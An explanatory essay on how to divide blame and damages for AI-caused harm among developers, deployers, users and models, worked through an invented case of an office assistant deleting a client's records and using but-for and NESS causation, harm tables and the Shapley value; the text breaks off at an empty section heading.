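# Apportioning Blame for AI-Caused Harm Among Developers, Deployers, Users and Models

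## The parties to an AI accident and what dividing blame means

Apportionment is the division of responsibility for one harm among the parties who contributed to it. Courts do it routinely after car crashes and chemical spills. It is harder after an AI accident because usually one firm builds the model, another puts it into a product, and someone else types the instruction that leads to the harm. Each can blame the others, often with some justification. Whoever apportions responsibility has to decide which of them count as parties, what each one's conduct contributed to the harm, how faulty that conduct was, and who pays.

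The running example is an invented case. Company P sells an office assistant, a program that reads and edits a customer's files on instruction. The program runs on an AI model from company D. A user, U, tells the assistant to clear out old files. The assistant deletes the records of one of U's clients, and the client loses $90,000.

Everyone involved had been careless. D knew that its model would delete or overwrite data without asking first, and shipped it anyway. P let the assistant change and delete files without requiring a person to confirm deletions. U's instruction was vague about which files counted as old.

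### Who the parties are

| Party | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds or trains the AI model | D |
| Deployer | Puts the model into a product or service and offers it to others | P |
| User | Instructs the system in the case at hand | U |
| Victim | Suffers the loss, and may have contributed to it | The client |
| Model | Produces the output or takes the action | The model that ran the deletion |
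| Suppliers | Provide data, software components or testing | None in the basic facts |

One firm can hold two of these roles. D might sell its own office assistant, and P might retrain D's model so heavily that P becomes a developer too. The Colorado General Assembly defined the developer role in *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The definition covers firms that make components for a covered system, and firms that deliberately modify a system so substantially that it becomes a covered one. It excludes the original maker if an unrelated party changes the system's intended use, and it excludes a component maker that had no actual knowledge that its component would end up in a covered system.

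The Colorado statute would not apply to the deleted records, since it covers only automated decisions about people in fields such as hiring, lending and housing. But from January 1, 2027, it requires developers to tell deployers about a covered system's known limitations and risks. If D had given P a similar warning, P's failure to add a confirmation step would look much worse; otherwise, more of the fault would be D's.

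Suppliers are easy to overlook when dividing blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that the people who build machine-learning systems seldom write everything themselves. They take toolkits, benchmark datasets and whole pre-trained models from large companies and adapt them to narrow uses that their makers may never have had in mind. If the maker of a pre-trained model left its intended use vague, the maker could share the blame for a bad adaptation.

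The model is on the list because it carried out the deletion, but most writers think it cannot be blamed.

### The problem of many hands

The more parties there are, the harder it is to say who is to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that "it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for the result (quoted in Braham and van Hees). Thompson criticized the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the group as a whole. He wanted to judge each official by their own causal contribution and freedom to act otherwise.

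The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the same problem in computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the four levels at which she found it. First, companies produce software with no single person in charge of every decision. Second, separate groups within a company write separate modules, often on top of other people's code. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, the program runs on hardware, so after an accident investigators may be unable to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them failed.

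The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a standard example. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* lists a failed microswitch, two prominent software errors, and fewer safety features than earlier versions had. Everyone who worked on such a machine can think their own part was too small to matter.

Machine learning makes harm harder to trace, because many people help build a pre-trained model before it becomes one component in somebody else's system. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing the harm as a technical problem that people can solve. That seems right for the deleted records, where a log of commands would show much of what happened. It is less obviously right for a bias introduced somewhere between the choice of data and the choice of model.

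Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which several people's actions together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The office assistant case looks like fragmented responsibility, because D is responsible for how the model behaves, P for what the model could access, and U for the wording of the request. It would be a void if all three had acted reasonably and the assistant had still deleted the records.

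Treating each firm as one party also hides the many hands inside D and P. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) objects to holding only individuals responsible, because that means punishing people who could not have prevented the outcome, or letting them "take responsibility" without consequences. Thompson also objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because its members are then all equally to blame or all equally excused. Treating the firm as one party matters little when dividing a sum of money, since the firm usually pays, but it loses important detail when dividing blame.

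### Causing harm, deserving blame, owing money

Calling someone "responsible" for an accident can mean that they caused it, deserve blame for it, or owe money for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers often conflate responsibility with liability, the duty to pay. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes the same distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and adds the responsibilities that come with a role, such as an engineer's duty to make a product acceptably safe.

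**Causing.** Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the conduct in question. If it would not have, the conduct was a cause. The American Law Institute, which publishes authoritative summaries of American law, adopts this "but-for" test in its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue.) The conduct need not be the only cause, so the presence of other causes is no defence. Robertson (2009) considers the test fully satisfactory in most cases.

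To apply it to the example, a court would ask separately whether a confirmation step, a model that checks before deleting, or a precise instruction would have saved the records. If the answer is yes each time, then D, P and U each caused the full $90,000 loss. The court has identified the causes but has not divided the loss among them, because the three amounts add up to $270,000, three times what the client lost.

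The test also fails when two causes were each sufficient on their own. If the records would have been lost with only D careless, and also with only P careless, then neither firm's carelessness was necessary, and on a strict reading neither firm caused the loss. This is called overdetermination, and the American Law Institute adds a rule to the but-for test to handle it. Thompson finds the same problem in the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient action.

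Cooper and colleagues follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in treating blame as causation plus fault. Porter and colleagues say that to deserve blame, a party must have been a cause of the harm, been able to choose otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

Thompson treats causation only as a threshold, which a party either passes or does not. Freedom and knowledge come in degrees, so blame can too. In his example, an oil company executive contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig did, but people may still fairly name the executive's failures among the most important causes if they were a dereliction of duty. By the same reasoning, D's knowledge counts heavily against it. U may not have known that the assistant could delete anything without asking, in which case U's vague sentence was a small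 fault, however large its effect.

**Owing money.** Negligence is the branch of tort law that matters most here. Under it, a party owes compensation if it had a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm of a kind the duty covered. But a party can owe money without deserving blame. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong (vicarious liability), and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without proof that it was careless (strict liability). A party can also deserve blame without owing money. If U had happened to keep a backup, D would have owed the client little or nothing, but its decision to ship the model would have been just as reckless.

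Mixing these up also harms people. Porter and colleagues describe a "liability sink", in which the person nearest to the accident tends to bear the legal cost because they are the easiest to sue. Their example is a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation from an AI tool. In the office case, the nearest person is U, who typed the last words before the files were lost.

Money also differs from blame in that shares of a $90,000 loss must add up to $90,000, while shares of blame need not add up to any fixed total. Thompson observes that after a large disaster, the harm can be greater than the sum of the faults of everyone who deserves blame. Two people can also each be fully to blame for the same act. So "D is 40 percent to blame" makes sense as a step towards dividing a cost, but is much harder to interpret as a moral verdict.

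### What the victim collects, and how the payers settle

Once several parties are liable, two separate questions remain, and people often confuse them. The first is how much the client can collect, and from whom. The second is how D, P and U then settle among themselves. Under joint and several liability, the client may be able to collect the full $90,000 from P alone. If P's proper share was a third, P can then seek the other $60,000 from D and U through a claim known as contribution. The American Law Institute's *Torts* volume on apportionment covers the two questions in separate parts, and it sets out five tracks for the first question alone.

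A great deal turns on whether the injury is divisible. In *Bradley v. Groves* (2010), which the legal research company Alexi summarises, a Canadian court called injuries divisible if one can separate them and assess the damages for each independently. Had D's flaw wiped the client's invoices while some unrelated mistake of P's wiped the contracts, each firm could pay for its own damage. A single deletion offers no such line to cut along, and that makes it an indivisible injury. Under an older American rule, as the law firm Gordon Rees' *What It Takes to Establish Divisible Harm Under CERCLA* puts it, each party who helps cause a single indivisible harm is liable for all of it. (CERCLA is the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites.)

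Harm is "indivisible" when nobody can sort the damage by cause. The term is slightly misleading, because a court can still divide the compensation owed on some other basis, usually fault.

Splitting damages by fault is called comparative fault, or comparative negligence. The jury assigns each party, including the victim, a percentage of the fault, and damages are divided in the same proportions. This approach has largely replaced contributory negligence, under which any fault by the victim barred recovery. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* distinguishes a pure form from a modified form, in which a victim whose fault reaches about half recovers nothing.

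Suppose the client had ignored repeated advice to keep copies, and a jury assigned the client 20 percent of the fault. The client would recover $72,000 under either form of comparative fault and nothing under contributory negligence. With 60 percent of the fault, the client would recover $36,000 in a pure system and nothing in a modified one. The law firm Finnegan explains that Colorado's new statute also uses relative fault to divide liability between developers and deployers, but only in discrimination cases.

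Edelman (2007), in *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?*, found that it remains uncertain what juries compare when they set these percentages, even though this is the most basic feature of the practice. He identified at least two methods of apportioning fault, which lead to radically different outcomes. Often nobody asks whether a jury that assigns D 40 percent is comparing how carelessly the parties behaved or how much each party's carelessness contributed to the loss.

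### The order of steps

Porter and colleagues recommend establishing causes and roles before turning to liability and blame, though they allow that one could start with the roles. Starting from blame is the riskier course, since the most visible person tends to attract it. For a loss like the client's, the work goes in this order:

1. State the harm exactly and list the parties. Thompson notes that the description of the outcome affects who turns out to be responsible for it. "The client lost its records" brings in all three parties, while "the assistant did not ask before deleting" is mostly about D and P.
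2. Fix a baseline for each party, meaning the careful conduct that will stand in for what the party actually did.
3. Work out the loss for every group of careless parties: D alone, D and P without U, and so on. Three parties make eight groups, counting the one in which everybody took care. The resulting list is the harm table.
4. Set aside any part of the loss that one party would have caused alone and that can be told apart from the rest. That party bears it.
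5. Divide what remains by a stated rule. One candidate is the Shapley value, which averages what each party's carelessness adds over every order in which the parties could come in. Decide here whether degrees of fault should shift the shares.
6. Apply the law on payment, first to what the client can collect from each party and then to the claims the payers have against one another.

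## The baseline: what would have happened if each party had taken care

Only the entry for all three parties in a harm table records what happened, which is that D, P and U were all careless and the client lost $90,000. The other entries estimate the harm in cases that didn't occur. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) defines the entry for each smaller group as the harm that would have occurred if nobody outside the group had committed a tort. The entry for the case where nobody was careless is zero by convention.

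To fill in the table for the deleted records, suppose there were two batches, recent records worth $60,000 and old records worth $30,000 that the client still needed. D's model overwrites recent files without asking when it tidies up. U's vague wording covers the old records, which U should have excluded. A person who read the list of changes before they ran would have caught both mistakes.

| Careless parties | Loss ($ thousands) | Reason |
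|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | |
| D | 0 | The confirmation step stops the overwriting |
| P | 0 | The model asks about recent files, and U names the right old ones |
| U | 0 | The confirmation step stops the deletion of old records |
| D and P | 60 | The model overwrites recent records and nobody checks |
| P and U | 30 | The model leaves recent records alone but deletes the old ones |
| D and U | 0 | The confirmation step stops both |
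| D, P and U | 90 | What actually happened |

Each party's care would have saved the difference between the last row and the row that leaves that party out. That is $60,000 for D, $90,000 for P and $30,000 for U. These savings add up to $180,000, twice the loss.

### Same accident, different tables

The table above assumes that a reasonable model would never have overwritten a recent file. Table 2 assumes instead that when D shipped its model, even careful developers' models overwrote some recent files, and that such a model would have destroyed half of the recent batch once P left out the confirmation step. Table 3 sets care aside and shows what would have happened if a party had not taken part at all. There would have been no model without D, no assistant without P, and no instruction without U.

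| Group | Table 1: reasonable care | Table 2: reasonable care, weaker models | Table 3: not taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| U | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D and P | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| P and U | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| D and U | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, P and U | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The assistant ran the same commands in all three cases, and the client lost the same amount of money. But D's share under the Shapley value (explained in the next section) is $30,000 in Table 1, $15,000 in Table 2 and $30,000 in Table 3, where U's share doubles.

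### Care or absence

One advantage of using a party's absence as the baseline is that nobody has to decide what careful conduct would have looked like. It is usually easy to say that there would have been no deletion without D's model.

Measuring each party against its absence makes careful parties pay. Suppose D had shipped a model as careful as anyone could ask for, so that the client lost only the old records through P and U's carelessness. Without D there would still have been no assistant and no loss. The table would then show 30 for all three parties together and 0 for every smaller group, and D would owe $10,000 under a rule that treats equal entries equally. It is also hard to decide whom to count as a party, since the electricity company took part too, and so did the client by having records.

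Courts avoid this by asking only about the culpable part of what a defendant did. *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases* (Fischer, 1992) explains the practice with a steam locomotive that runs without a spark arrester, a device that holds back sparks, and sets fire to the brush beside the track. The victim has to show that an arrester would have prevented the fire, not just that there would have been no fire without the train. But if the weather was so dangerous that the railroad should not have run the engine at all, the right comparison is with not running the train.

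Taking care sometimes means not acting at all. If D's model was so unreliable that no sensible firm would have released it, D's baseline is not releasing it, while P's and U's baselines stay the same. It still matters what P would have done without D's model, because P might have bought a rival's model with the same flaw.

Fischer also reports an opposing view from the legal scholar Leon Green, who would have counted any part of the defendant's conduct as a cause and used the duty of care to limit liability. Most courts have rejected this view. It would work especially badly for apportionment, because the duty of care can determine whether the defendant is liable but not how much of the loss the defendant's carelessness added.

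### What would reasonable care have been?

A reasonable-care baseline needs a standard, which each party may be able to meet in several ways. D could have made the model ask first, or perhaps shipped it with a clear warning. P could have added a confirmation step or kept a recoverable copy of every deleted file. The fairest baseline is probably the least demanding conduct that would have satisfied the duty, since the party was free to choose it. But if D owed only a warning, the entry for P and U depends on whether P would have read it and acted on it.

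Fischer shows how the number of such questions grows. To blame the fire on the locomotive, a court must ask whether a spark landed on the plant and whether that spark ignited it. To blame the missing arrester, the court must also ask whether an arrester would have held back that spark. This third question is easy to answer if arresters stop 99.9 percent of sparks and much harder if they stop 70 percent. If the victim sues the locomotive's manufacturer for not telling the railroad to fit an arrester, a fourth question is whether the railroad would have listened.

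The zero for D and U in Table 1 depends on a similar guess, that U would not have clicked through the confirmation prompt without reading it. People often do. If U would have, D and U's carelessness would have cost the client the full $90,000 even with the prompt in place, and P's failure to add one made no difference. When a missing precaution was meant to prevent exactly the kind of accident that happened, courts often accept weak evidence that it would have worked, or presume so until the defendant proves otherwise. In the office case, a presumption would keep the zero in place unless P could prove that U would have clicked through.

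The standard also changes over time. In *Basko v. Sterling Drug*, a case Fischer discusses, a patient took two drugs from the same manufacturer, either of which could have caused the patient's eye damage. The manufacturer didn't adequately warn about either drug, but this failure was negligent only for the second, which the patient took from 1959 to 1961. The patient took the first from 1953 to 1957, and nobody could have known of the danger until after 1957.

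With AI models, conduct that is excusable may become careless within months. D will argue for Table 2 because other developers' models were no better at the time, and P will argue for Table 1. D's conduct is judged as of the date it occurred, not the date of the trial. But if D runs the model on its own servers and can update it at any time, its conduct continues after release, and D may be held responsible for leaving the old version running after better ones became possible.

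Under Table 2, if every developer ships models that overwrite files, then the "reasonable" model overwrites files too, and $30,000 of the loss becomes the result of P's carelessness alone. That is defensible if P knew what models of the day were like and so could have planned for it, but much less so if the developers knew and kept quiet.

### Baselines in simulations

Researchers who study groups of AI agents also have to choose baselines. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy, a stock market and a social network in which language models acted as the people. When something extreme happened, such as a period of highly unpredictable inflation, they reran the simulation, replacing some of the agents' actions with ones that experts had marked as safe.

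The safe action differed between simulations. In the stock market it was to hold the current portfolio, and in the social network it was to do nothing. In the economy it was to work and consume at a fixed rate of 80 percent. An agent that stopped working and spending would not have been neutral, so Tang and colleagues chose a baseline that kept basic economic activity going without causing a shock.

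They also counted only the risk above the level found in a run where every action was safe. The same subtraction makes sense for accidents. If the client would have lost $5,000 of records even if everyone had been careful, only $85,000 is left to divide.

To check their method, Tang and colleagues took the ten actions with the highest blame scores and replaced them with safe ones. In the economy run on GPT-4o mini, this cut the risk by 45 percent, compared with 8 percent when they replaced ten actions chosen at random. This is decent evidence that the scores identify actions that mattered in the simulation. The check does not support the choice of baseline, because it used the same safe actions that the scores assumed.

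*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) instead draws the replacement actions at random from a baseline policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action. For the office assistant, such a policy might imitate the typical deployer. If typical deployers leave out confirmation steps, P would look nearly blameless for doing the same. This kind of baseline is therefore better for detecting unusual conduct than careless conduct.

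The same AI model may delete different files when it gets the same instruction twice, so many entries in an AI harm table will be averages over possible outcomes. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes this randomness in its account of responsibility, whereas an earlier Shapley-based account assumed fixed outcomes.

### When nobody's carelessness was necessary

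In all three tables, taking away any one party reduces the loss. This isn't always true when the harm is overdetermined. Ferey and Dehez take two examples from the American Law Institute. In one, Rosaria and Vincenzo each leave a campfire burning in a dry forest, and the fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. In the other, Able, Baker and Charlie carelessly lean on Paul's car at the top of a mountain, and it rolls over the edge. The weight of any two of them would have been enough to push it over, but not the weight of one.

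| Careless parties | Two fires | Paul's car |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Full loss | 0 |
| Any two | Full loss | Full loss |
| All three | (only two parties) | Full loss |

Under the but-for test, everyone escapes liability, because Rosaria and Vincenzo can each point to the other's fire, and Able, Baker and Charlie can each point to the other two. Ferey and Dehez attribute this failure to the test's single comparison, between what happens when everyone is careless and what happens when everyone but one person is. If Able's push adds nothing to Baker's and Charlie's together, the test treats Able as irrelevant, even though Able and Baker would have sent the car over without Charlie.

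The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test fixes this by looking at smaller groups. It comes mainly from the legal scholar Richard Wright, who built on H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Able's and Baker's pushes together are enough to send the car over, but Baker's alone is not, so Able's push is a cause. The same reasoning applies to Baker's and Charlie's pushes. A driver's speeding on a distant highway at the time is not a cause, because it is not a necessary part of any set of conditions that was enough to send the car over.

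American courts reached a similar result for fires long ago. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) recounts the *Anderson* case, in which a court held a railway liable even though another fire would have done all the damage anyway. The American Law Institute followed *Anderson* in section 27 of its *Restatement*, which adds a rule to the but-for test.

The right result is less obvious if the other fire was nobody's fault. Some older courts did not hold the wrongdoer liable, because the victim would have suffered the same loss anyway. According to Fischer, most modern courts do hold the wrongdoer liable, and Sebok (2024) reads section 27 as firmly adopting *Anderson*'s position on this point too. So P could not escape liability by showing that a blameless disk failure would have wiped the records at the same moment. Sebok writes in *Damages* that section 27 left the division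 of damages for later, and that a newer *Restatement* provision makes two wrongdoers in this position both liable for all or part of the damages.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility* sets out the view that causation means only necessity, so an unnecessary event cannot be a cause. On that view, a court needs a reason other than causation to make Rosaria pay. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court of Massachusetts has also kept the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. Beckers (2020) combines the two ideas in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* by adding to the NESS test a requirement that the cause made a difference.

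### Two failures to act

Overdetermination in AI accidents will probably arise most often when two parties both fail to act. Fischer describes a rental company that fails to repair a car's brakes and a driver who fails to press them in time. The company can argue that repairing the brakes would not have helped because the driver did not press them in time, while the driver can argue that pressing them would not have helped because they were faulty.

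Now suppose that D never warned P that the model overwrites files, and that P never read D's documentation but would have added a confirmation step if it had read a warning. Either D's silence or P's failure to read would have been enough on its own for the loss to occur, so the table is the same as the one for the two fires.

Courts are much less consistent here than with fires. In the 1928 case behind the brakes example, the Alabama Supreme Court held that the rental company was not liable. In a 1990 Montana case, a bank had not disclosed information to a business that might have failed anyway in a bad economy. The court compared the case to the two fires and let the jury decide whether the nondisclosure was a "substantial factor" in the loss. Fischer points out that courts have never meaningfully defined that phrase, so juries get little guidance. For D and P the fire comparison seems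 right, since otherwise the client would collect nothing from either.

### Can one party be more of a cause than another?

The NESS test only gives a yes or a no on whether a party was a cause. Ferey and Dehez show why that may not be enough, using the example of a pond where fish die once the poison exceeds 75 units. One firm adds 50 units and two others add 30 each. Under the but-for test, only the biggest polluter is a cause, although its 50 units alone would not have killed any fish. Under the NESS test, all three firms are causes, but the test does not distinguish the biggest polluter from the other two.

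Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, try to measure the difference. They accept that a party is either necessary or not in any one sufficient set, but they count the sets in which each party is necessary. In the pond example, the big polluter is necessary in three sets, the two that pair it with one small polluter and the one that includes both. Each small polluter is necessary only in the set that pairs it with the big one. The big polluter's share of the causation is therefore three fifths, and each small polluter's is one fifth.

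Each party's share of the causation depends on which sufficient sets one counts. Lawyers usually use a strong version of the NESS test, which counts only sets with no unnecessary members. Braham and van Hees test it on a five-person committee in which a motion passes if the chair votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote yes. The chair belongs to only one such set, which has no other members, while each of the others belongs to three. The strong version therefore gives the chair 1/13 of the causation and each of the others 3/13, although the chair could have passed the motion alone. The weak version also counts sets with unnecessary members. The chair is then necessary in 11 sets and each of the others still in three, so the chair gets 11/23 and the others 3/23 each. Braham and van Hees prefer the weak version because this result is far more sensible.

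The count measures how often a party would have been decisive across the groups of parties that might have acted without the rest. It won't satisfy someone who thinks causation is physical, because it ignores how much force or poison each party contributed, but readers can at least check it against the harm table.

### Who could have stopped it, and when

A harm table does not record who acted first or what anyone knew. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, include both. They treat an accident as a game in which the players move in turn, and they define three kinds of responsibility for a bad outcome. Each belongs to the smallest groups that meet its condition:

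- Forward responsibility: before the game starts, the group has a plan that would prevent the outcome whatever the others do.
- Strategic responsibility: at some point in what actually happened, the group could still have made sure of preventing the outcome, given what its members knew.
- Causal responsibility: a different plan by the group would have prevented the outcome, with the other players' plans held fixed. Knowledge does not matter. Baier and colleagues prove that this is the but-for test, applied to groups as well as individuals.

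*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) notes that forward responsibility is most useful while people are still designing a system, and the backward-looking kinds are most useful once something has gone wrong. In Table 1, a confirmation step from P would have ensured that the client lost nothing, and P could have added it without knowing about D's flaw. D and U could have ensured this only by both being careful. In Table 2, the client would have lost money even if D and U had both been careful, because P's carelessness alone costs $30,000.

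These results assume that each party could choose only between care and carelessness. Baier and colleagues deliberately leave out norms, so in their account a player's alternative can be anything the player could have done. If D could have stayed out of the business, then D too could have prevented the loss, and the analysis returns to the baseline of Table 3.

Strategic responsibility can fall entirely on the last person who could have helped. In one of Baier and colleagues' examples, three accident victims need first aid and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. Only the first and third do. All the strategic responsibility for the death falls on the fourth, who knew that one more helper would save everyone, while the second could still hope that others would step in.

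This is a reasonable way to think about blame, but a poor rule for dividing money. Suppose P's staff had watched the assistant start overwriting files and had not pressed the stop button. P would carry all the strategic responsibility, and D would pay nothing for a flaw it knew about. Developers would then have less reason to fix flaws that somebody downstream might catch. Under a harm table, a party's share doesn't rise or fall because it acted last. If P's knowledge makes its failure worse, that should count when fault is weighed.

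Order also matters when one party's conduct depends on another's. In another example from Baier and colleagues, guard 1 loads a gun for guard 2, who does not shoot. Guard 3 then shoots the prisoner with a gun that was already loaded. If guard 3 would have shot anyway, guard 3 bears all the causal responsibility. If guard 3 shot only to finish what guard 1 had started, guards 1 and 3 each bear half.

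The same problem arises if P left out the confirmation step because D had said nothing about overwriting. If we hold P's conduct fixed, D's care would have saved $60,000, as in Table 1. If P would have added the step after a warning from D, D's care would have saved all $90,000. Tang and colleagues hold conduct fixed, so any action they do not replace is repeated exactly. Baier and colleagues hold plans fixed, and a plan can include reactions to what others do. When the duty was to warn, letting P react seems right, since a warning is meant to change what someone else does.

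Timing is hardest to handle when two causes are each sufficient but one takes effect first. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. On an influential account by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Baier and colleagues hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. They compare them to two assassins who, without knowing of each other, shoot the same person at the same moment, and argue that nobody would excuse the one whose bullet arrived second. A harm table also treats the two throws alike, because either would have broken the bottle.

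That is less convincing when the gap is longer. Suppose D's flaw wiped the records at noon, and an unrelated script of P's would have wiped them at one o'clock. P's script found nothing to delete, so charging P for half the loss would be strange. The American Law Institute's commentary, which Ferey and Dehez quote, limits section 27 to causes that were each in operation when the harm occurred. Under that rule, P's script is left out of the table. The rule is harder to apply to Billy's stone, which was already in the air.

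## The Shapley value, its axioms and its rivals

If each party in Table 1 paid for all the loss its care would have prevented, the payments would total twice what the client lost. The Shapley value reduces the total to $90,000. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group of players can earn together, and it works equally well for dividing losses. The calculation starts with all three parties being careful, then has them turn careless one at a time. Each party is charged the extra loss that appears when it turns careless. Its share is the average of those charges over every possible order.

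| Order of turning careless | D ($ thousands) | P | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, P, U | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| D, U, P | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| P, D, U | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| P, U, D | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| U, D, P | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| U, P, D | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 45 | 15 |

In the first row, D's flaw does no damage at first because P's confirmation step catches it. When P drops that step, the recent records are lost, and when U then gives the vague instruction, the old ones are lost too.

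A quicker method gives the same answer. Losing the recent records took carelessness by both D and P, so they split the $60,000 equally. Losing the old records took carelessness by both P and U, so they split the $30,000 equally. P therefore pays $45,000 in total.

The six orders have nothing to do with when anyone acted.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the general formula for the share of party *i*:

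$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

Here *n* is the number of parties, *S* runs through every group that includes *i*, and *v(S)* is the harm table's entry for that group. The square bracket is *i*'s marginal contribution to the group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which *i* arrives just after the group's other members. With three parties, the fraction is 1/3 when *i* is alone, 1/6 for a pair and 1/3 for all three. D adds 60 when it joins P and 60 when it joins P and U together, so D's share is 60/6 + 60/3 = 30.

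### Shares in the other tables

In Table 2, where even careful developers' models overwrite some files, P's carelessness alone causes $30,000 of harm, and P pays all of it. If P is careless, D's flaw adds $30,000 and U's wording adds another $30,000. P splits the first amount equally with D and the second equally with U, so D pays $15,000, P pays $60,000 and U pays $15,000. In Table 3, no harm occurs unless all three take part, so each pays $30,000.

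With the two fires, whoever comes first in an order is charged for the whole lodge and the other is charged nothing. Rosaria and Vincenzo each come first in half of the orders, so each pays half. With Paul's car, the second person to lean on it sends it over the edge and is charged for it. Able, Baker and Charlie each come second in a third of the orders, so each pays a third.

In the fish pond case, the Shapley value assigns two thirds of the blame to the firm that added 50 units of poison and a sixth to each of the two firms that added 30. The largest polluter takes all the blame in four of the six orders in which the firms can be added, the exceptions being the two in which it comes first. Its share is slightly higher than the three fifths that Braham and van Hees give it.

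### Four axioms

The usual defence of averaging over orders, which may look arbitrary, is that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four fairly modest conditions, or axioms. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) and *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter) explain what such conditions mean in law.

1. Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole loss. The victim recovers everything and, punitive damages aside, nothing more.
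2. Null player: a party whose carelessness adds nothing to the loss of any group pays nothing. Without a causal link to the harm, there is no responsibility for it.
3. Symmetry: two parties that add the same amount to every group pay the same.
4. Additivity: if the loss has several parts, dividing each part separately and adding up the results gives the same shares as dividing the total. Lawyers call such parts heads of damage, and a court could settle the recent records in March and the old ones in June without changing anyone's bill.

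Fewer people escape blame under the null player axiom than under the but-for test. Ferey and Dehez stress that being unnecessary is different from contributing nothing. Able's push was unnecessary, but Able is not a null player, because the push adds the whole loss when only one of the others is leaning.

Symmetry is the axiom that needs the most scrutiny, because it gives D and P equal shares whenever their rows in the table match, even if D acted recklessly and P made an honest mistake. Courts that want to take fault into account can drop symmetry and use a weighted Shapley value.

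Only one rule satisfies all four axioms, because the harm table can be broken into simple pieces and the axioms fix the payments for each piece. In each piece, a fixed sum is lost if every member of some group is careless, and nothing is lost otherwise. Table 1 has two such pieces, $60,000 for D and P and $30,000 for P and U. In the first piece, U is a null player and pays nothing, while D and P are interchangeable and pay the same. By efficiency, their payments add up to $60,000, so each pays $30,000. The same reasoning fixes the payments for the second piece. By additivity, each party's total payment is the sum of its payments for the two pieces.

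Every harm table breaks down like this in exactly one way, though some pieces may be negative. For the two fires, the pieces are the full loss for Rosaria alone, the full loss for Vincenzo alone, and minus the full loss for the pair, which corrects for counting the lodge twice. Rosaria pays her own piece plus half of the pair's negative piece, which comes to half the loss.

### Doing without additivity

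Additivity is the easiest axiom to doubt, because it concerns bookkeeping more than fairness and excludes some reasonable policies. Suppose a legislature capped what any user pays at $10,000 per claim. A client could then collect more from a user by splitting one accident into several claims, so the cap violates additivity. Someone who supports the cap will therefore not accept an argument for the Shapley value that assumes additivity.

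The economist H. Peyton Young avoided this problem in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985) by keeping efficiency and symmetry and replacing the other two axioms with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that a party's share not fall if the table changes so that the party's marginal contribution to every group rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies these three axioms.

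A party's share therefore depends only on its own marginal contributions. In both Table 1 and Table 2, U adds $30,000 to any group that contains P and nothing to any other group. U pays $15,000 in both, although P's share rises from $45,000 to $60,000 and D's falls from $30,000 to $15,000. The dispute between D and P about how good a careful developer's model would have been does not affect what U pays.

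That seems a better reason to accept the value than additivity. A defendant can reasonably ask why their bill should change because of somebody else's record when that record doesn't affect the harm the defendant added. The cap on users still fails, this time because D or P has to pay what U does not, even though their own contributions haven't changed.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the four axioms single out the Shapley value even when one applies them only to the harm table at hand, the smaller tables one gets by leaving parties out, and the sums and differences of these. This largely answers the possible objection that a judge has one case to decide and need not care how a rule treats every imaginable harm table.

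### Divisions nobody can object to

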